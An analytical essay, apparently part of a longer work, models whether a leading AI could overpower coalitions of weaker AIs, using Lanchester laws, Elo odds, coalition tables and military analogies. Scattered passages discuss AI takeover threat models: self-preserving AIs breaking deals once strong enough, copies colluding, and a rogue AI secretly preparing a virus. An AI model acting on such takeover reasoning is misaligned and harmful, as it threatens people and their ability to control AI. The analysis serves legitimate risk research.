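In most tests with AI agents, the strong system and the weak ones work separately on the same problem, and neither side can interfere with the other. Rival systems could also attack or steal from each other, or form alliances. Few measurements of that kind of contest exist, so the debate about it relies mainly on argument. The central question is whether one AI system, or whoever controls it, could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a position strong enough to get the outcome it prefers even if all the others combined against it.

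### Arguments for numbers

Some politicians and AI companies want their country to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best humans at every kind of mental work. They tend to assume that the winner could dominate everyone else. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions this assumption by imagining AI advancing through numbered levels. The assumption holds if a system at some level can overpower every system one level below. But perhaps no single step gives that large an advantage, and a system at level 30 could dominate rivals at level 15 but not those just behind it. An AI that could easily defeat today's systems might then be unable to defeat the rivals it would face.

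They also doubt that anyone could get so far ahead. If extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, catching up is easier than pushing forward. Rivals can train their own models on the answers of the leader's model (distillation), or steal that model. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of computer security, and only level 5 would keep out a determined state. A government that expected to lose the race might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

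*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly argues that a decisive military advantage would require an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap, because rivals would be unlikely to stand by during a gradual one. The advantage would also have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to retaliate.

Stealing the leader's AI can close a gap of any size, but only if the theft happens before the leader uses its advantage and the thief has enough computers to run the stolen system.

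A more general argument for numbers is that companies, armies and governments can do things that none of their members could do alone, even if a hundred people together are only ten times as productive as one. However capable an AI system becomes, a team of such systems should therefore be more capable still. This is probably right, but it doesn't favour the weaker side, because the stronger side can form teams too.

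### Arguments for quality

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that a lead of "mere months could be decisive". As *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains, his reason is that AI may start to speed up its own development, a process known as an intelligence explosion. A few months could then separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones.

For example, suppose a rival is four months behind when the leader's progress suddenly becomes ten times as fast. The rival reaches the same point four months later, but by then the leader has made 40 months' worth of progress at the old pace. The leader is still four months ahead in time, but the gap in capability is ten times as large.

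Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would make people more likely to lose control of their AI, so no country would end up with the advantage. That is a good argument against racing, because it shows that the leading AI's owners might not benefit. But it doesn't show that the AI itself would fail to overpower its rivals.

The leader might also strike before its rivals are ready. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, model this in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the question of whether one superintelligent system or several will shape the future. Let A be the time the leader needs to prepare and carry out an attack, D the time a rival needs to build a defence, and L the rival's lag. The leader wins if

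A < D + L

If a rival is four months behind and needs one month to build its defence, the leader has five months to attack. With the rival's lag set at about 15, the attack time at about 30 and the defence time at about 3 (in any unit of time), and some random variation in each, the leader wins only about 0.3 per cent of the time. With a lag of 60 and an attack time of 6, the leader is almost certain to win.

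This model has no quality multiplier. Greater capability helps the leader only by shortening its attack or lengthening its lead. But the model assumes that a decisive attack exists, since it defines an attack as anything that permanently disempowers an undefended rival. It also assumes that a finished defence always works, that the systems meet only once and that they never bargain.

The leading AI may not have to defeat every rival. It could win some over, as the conquistadors did in the cases Kokotajlo used as precedents for an AI takeover.

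### The stronger side may also be the larger one

All these arguments treat the leader as a single system, but it could run many copies. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky points out that training an advanced AI takes far more computing power than running it. He estimates that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. The number of copies would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

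Karnofsky was comparing AIs with humans, who can't copy themselves. In a contest between AIs, the weaker ones can also be copied, so the numbers depend on how much computing power each side has. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the United States has roughly ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China. If a leader had ten times a rival's computing power, and each copy of its model needed five times as much to run, it could run two copies for each of the rival's and would need no edge in quality.

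Ten such rivals together would have as much computing power as the leader, and their models, being cheaper to run, would outnumber the leader's 5 to 1. If they fought as one force, the leader would need a quality edge of 5 under the linear law or 25 under the square law. The ratio of computing power divided by the ratio of running costs is therefore a better starting point than the number of companies or countries on each side.

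### Current capability leads

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses the index to compare closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It also compares American models with Chinese ones.

| Leader and follower | Measure | Lead |
|---|---|---|
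| Closed over open-weight models, since January 2026 | Capabilities index | 4 months on average, or 8 points |
| Closed over open-weight models, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |
| American over Chinese models, since 2023 | Capabilities index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

The cyber figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the comparison between countries comes from another Epoch AI analysis. The leading system's nearest rival may be another closed model, which would make the real lead shorter than the table suggests.

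The lead may also be longer than the index suggests. *how far behind are open models* reports that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. If the index understates the lead to the same degree, the four-month lead could be nearly eight months.

### Benchmark scores and ratings are not kill rates

Lanchester's equations require a kill rate, and no benchmark measures how quickly one AI can put another out of action. Benchmark gaps can also be misleading measures of general ability. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that leads in AI are unlikely to last, based partly on the fact that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On one test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year.

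Some of that may be because both models already answered nearly all the questions correctly. A system that succeeds 99 per cent of the time is only one percentage point ahead of one that succeeds 98 per cent of the time, but the weaker system makes twice as many mistakes, and mistakes compound over a long task.

Ratings come closer to what is needed because they come from contests. In the Elo system, which chess players use, a player who is d points ahead has an expected score of

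1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 91 per cent. If that is the chance of winning each game, a system 400 points ahead has about a 39 per cent chance of beating ten opponents in a row (0.91 to the tenth power). But if the contest goes to whichever side wins more of the ten games, the same system wins 99.9 per cent of the time.

An expected score also counts a draw as half a win. A player who never loses but draws 18 per cent of games has the same 91 per cent score, but only a 13 per cent chance of winning ten games in a row. Adding up the ratings of an alliance's members also doesn't give a rating for the alliance, because only differences between ratings have meaning.

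The nearest military case is the Me 262. Its supposed 9-to-1 advantage offsets being outnumbered 3 to 1 only if the 9 is a ratio of kill rates. Using the wrong unit can make the required edge look too high or too low.

### How many systems can join the same contest

The ten opponents above came one at a time. To see what happens if they attack together, suppose the leader and each opponent land decisive blows at random, each at a constant rate. If the leader has a 91 per cent chance of winning a duel, it lands decisive blows at 10 times the rate of each opponent.

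| How ten rivals attack | Chance that a leader 400 points ahead beats them all | Lead needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| One after another | 39% | about 460 points |
| All at once | 1.5% | about 750 points |

A lead of 400 points gives better than even odds against seven rivals faced one at a time, but against only three at once. This is the advantage that a single unit gains by dividing its enemies under Lanchester's square law.

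Software seldom has to wait its turn as tanks do. Thousands of systems can search the same network for weaknesses at once, as in an air battle where every pilot can find a target, and this raises the edge the leader needs. Other contests are more like Goodwood, where most of the British tanks waited behind a minefield. If the rivals all need the same laboratory or factory, or if each step of the work depends on the one before (as in the planning task where teams of agents did worse than one), extra systems add little and the leader needs a smaller edge.

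Physical bottlenecks can also delay the leader. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that it is hard to predict whether better AI could greatly change a country's military capability without new physical systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a related view, that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. If that view is right, a leader in AI would have to use its lead to build drones or missiles before it gained a military advantage, and its rivals could respond in the meantime.

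### Whether the weaker systems would fight together

A coalition of weaker AIs needs a common goal and members that trust each other. Their owners may be competitors or hostile governments, and some of them might prefer the strongest AI to their other rivals. The closest historical parallel is the conquest of Mexico, where Cortés could not have taken Tenochtitlan without help from the Mexica's local enemies.

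Defections greatly reduce the edge a leader needs. The table shows how much better one leader has to be than each of ten equal rivals. The last row uses MacKay's rule for mixed forces.

| What the ten rivals do | Edge needed, linear law | Edge needed, square law |
|---|---|---|
| All ten fight the leader | 10 | 100 |
| Three stay out | 7 | 49 |
| Three join the leader | 4 | 9.3 |

Under the square law, winning over three of the ten rivals helps the leader as much as becoming almost 11 times as effective.

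The leading AI may not be able to win over the weaker ones. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that a weaker AI has no reason to make concessions, because the leader would still gain by attacking afterwards. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that deals between humans and AI tend to hold while neither side can be sure of winning a conflict, and that a self-preserving AI might keep one only until it was strong enough to take over. But people sometimes make bargains that the other side has little reason to keep, as the Inca did when they collected a ransom for their captive emperor, whom the Spaniards then killed. Weaker AIs might be better than people at spotting such bargains, or they might accept them for lack of a better option.

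The rivals may also be too cautious to attack. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, an AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead is less likely to attack, because it needs to protect itself and has less chance of success. Both reasons become stronger as the number of rivals grows. This makes it harder for any one system to take over, but it also makes a joint attack on the leader less likely. A leader that only wants to be left alone therefore needs a much smaller edge than one that wants to defeat every rival.

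Copies of one model might cooperate more easily than different models would. Bengio and colleagues think several instances of the same system, or a system and its improved versions, could naturally collude if they had the same goals. But copies might end up with different goals if their owners train them further for different jobs, or if each copy puts its own survival first. If copies do cooperate easily, the leader's copies would probably work together better than rival systems from ten developers.

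### Copies that fail together

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) recommends using a group of different AI models, rather than more copies of one, to watch for trouble in financial markets, because copies of the same model tend to fail in the same situations.

The Syrian pilots of 1982 were vulnerable in a similar way, because they all depended on the same few ground controllers. When the weaker side is this uniform, the leader needs a smaller edge. If the ten opponents in the Elo example are copies that always win or lose together, the leader's chance of beating all ten rises from 39 per cent to 91 per cent, the same as its chance of beating one.

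The leader's own copies could also share a flaw, and a rival that found it might be able to disable them all, even if there were hundreds of millions. Ten independently built rivals would have more chances to find that flaw than ten copies of one system, and they might not have it themselves.

This also makes stealing or distilling the leader's model less useful than it seems. A rival that steals the model closes the gap in capability, but the leader can study the stolen system's weaknesses on its own copy. A model trained on the leader's answers may also have some of the same weaknesses.

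### Wearing the enemy down or winning with one blow

In a war of attrition, occasional successes add up, so the average matters. Suppose two sides steal coins from each other, and the coins pay for the computers they run on. One side has a hundred weak systems, each with a 10 per cent chance of stealing one coin per round. The other has one strong system with a 50 per cent chance of stealing 20. Each side takes 10 coins per round on average, so they wear each other down equally fast.

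Now suppose that a large enough loss in a single round shuts a side down for good.

| Loss that shuts a side down | Chance per round for the hundred weak systems | Chance per round for the strong system |
|---|---|---|
| 5 coins | 98% | 50% |
| 15 coins | 7% | 50% |

If a small loss is enough, the many are better off, because they almost always steal a few coins. If it takes a big one, only the strong system has much chance of a knockout. The result also depends on the weak systems succeeding or failing independently. If they all succeed or fail together, they take 100 coins 10 per cent of the time and nothing otherwise, which leaves them with a 10 per cent chance in both rows. (The game assumes that nobody can hide an attack and that the weak systems cost nothing extra to run. Hidden traps would probably favour the strong system.)

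Cajamarca came closest to a contest settled by a single blow, the capture of Atahualpa. If an AI's rivals all take orders from one government, or run in one data centre, it similarly needs a far smaller edge than you would expect from their numbers. If they have no common centre, like the Mapuche in Chile, it has to defeat them separately. With an independent 90 per cent chance of surprising each of ten rivals, it would surprise all ten only 35 per cent of the time. Attacking so many rivals would also divide its resources and slow each attack.

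One success can also be enough for the weaker side. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that when attempts are cheap, it can be worth using an AI whose chance of success per attempt is a tiny fraction of a good human team's.

Bengio and colleagues think a single hostile system might do immense damage even if equally capable friendly ones existed, because it could pick the attack that is hardest to stop. Their example is a deadly, contagious virus that an AI prepares in secret. Friendly AIs might design a vaccine quickly, but testing, making and distributing it could take months or years. More defenders, or slightly better ones, would not shorten those delays much.

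This is a strong argument about damage but a weaker one about victory. Bengio and colleagues accept that, until robots are good enough, a rogue AI would depend on people for energy and hardware. Killing many of those people could leave the AI worse off, even if its rivals could not stop it.

### Prepared defences and mistakes

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), drawing on work by Rebecca Slayton, argues that the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace depends on what it costs each side to build and manage a capable organisation. This is its answer to the common claim that the attacker has the advantage because it needs only one way in, while the defender has to guard everything. AI could lower these organisational costs faster for the attacker than for the defender, or the other way round.

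Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe how the balance between attacker and defender can change as both put in more effort. Suppose a system has ten weaknesses, and the attacker and defender search for them independently. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one that the defender has missed.

| Attacker's chance of finding each weakness | Defender's chance of finding each weakness | Chance that the attacker gets in |
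|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 91% |
| 90% | 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 90% | 65% |
| 90% | 99% | 9% |

When both sides search harder, the defender benefits. Once both are good, a better attacker gains only a few percentage points, while a more careful defender keeps out almost every attacker. The table leaves out the possibility that a far superior attacker might find kinds of weakness nobody knew existed.

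In Biddle's simulations of 73 Easting, the American edge in kill rate also depended on the defender's mistakes, and it almost disappeared when the Iraqis made neither of their two main ones. According to a course page from Aalborg University, Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War to illustrate the military advantage that superintelligence would bring. The Gulf War shows how one-sided a war can be, but it is a poor basis for a multiplier because so much depended on Iraqi errors and the Coalition also had more troops in the theatre.

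Rivals that have already fixed their systems and kept backups are like the garrison at Rorke's Drift behind its wall. A leader would need a larger edge to defeat them than it would against unprepared rivals. But *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) warns that the benefits of greater investment depend on companies actually investing more. Many could be slow to install a fix even when one exists.

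The delay between the publication of a security fix and its delivery to users can be enough for a fairly weak attacker. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. The attacks covered six releases and cost about $1,000 each. The fix showed where the weakness was, so the attacker did not have to be the best model available.

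The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that work on defensive AI may also speed up offence and shift the balance between the two, sometimes unpredictably. It cites a study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity. A leader could therefore need a large edge over its rivals to break into a well-kept computer network, but only a small edge over the same rivals to cause harm with a pathogen.

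### Why months do not give a multiplier

To turn a four-month lead into a multiplier, we would need to know how much capability four months adds, how much that capability helps in a particular contest, and how quickly the advantage shrinks as more rivals join. Epoch AI's figures help with the first, since four months currently corresponds to about 8 index points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But the index does not measure how many copies of GPT-5 it would take to match one copy of GPT-5.5 in a fight over a computer network, and the answer could be quite different for persuasion or weapons design.

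Even if we knew the multiplier, we would still need to find the exponent on numbers. If AI progress speeds up, AI systems will also gain more capability in four months than they do now. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the level of intelligence needed for a decisive strategic advantage as an open research question.

Researchers could measure part of this. They could put one copy of a newer model on a simulated network against 1, 3, 10 and 30 copies of an older one, let both sides attack and defend, and record which side keeps control. If the newer model broke even against three opponents, they could then limit how many opponents had access at once and see whether it could hold off more. They could also replace some of the older copies with different models, or give the older copies time to fix their systems first. These tests would produce a multiplier for those models on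 that network, which could change with a different opponent, as Dupuy's figures for German divisions did.
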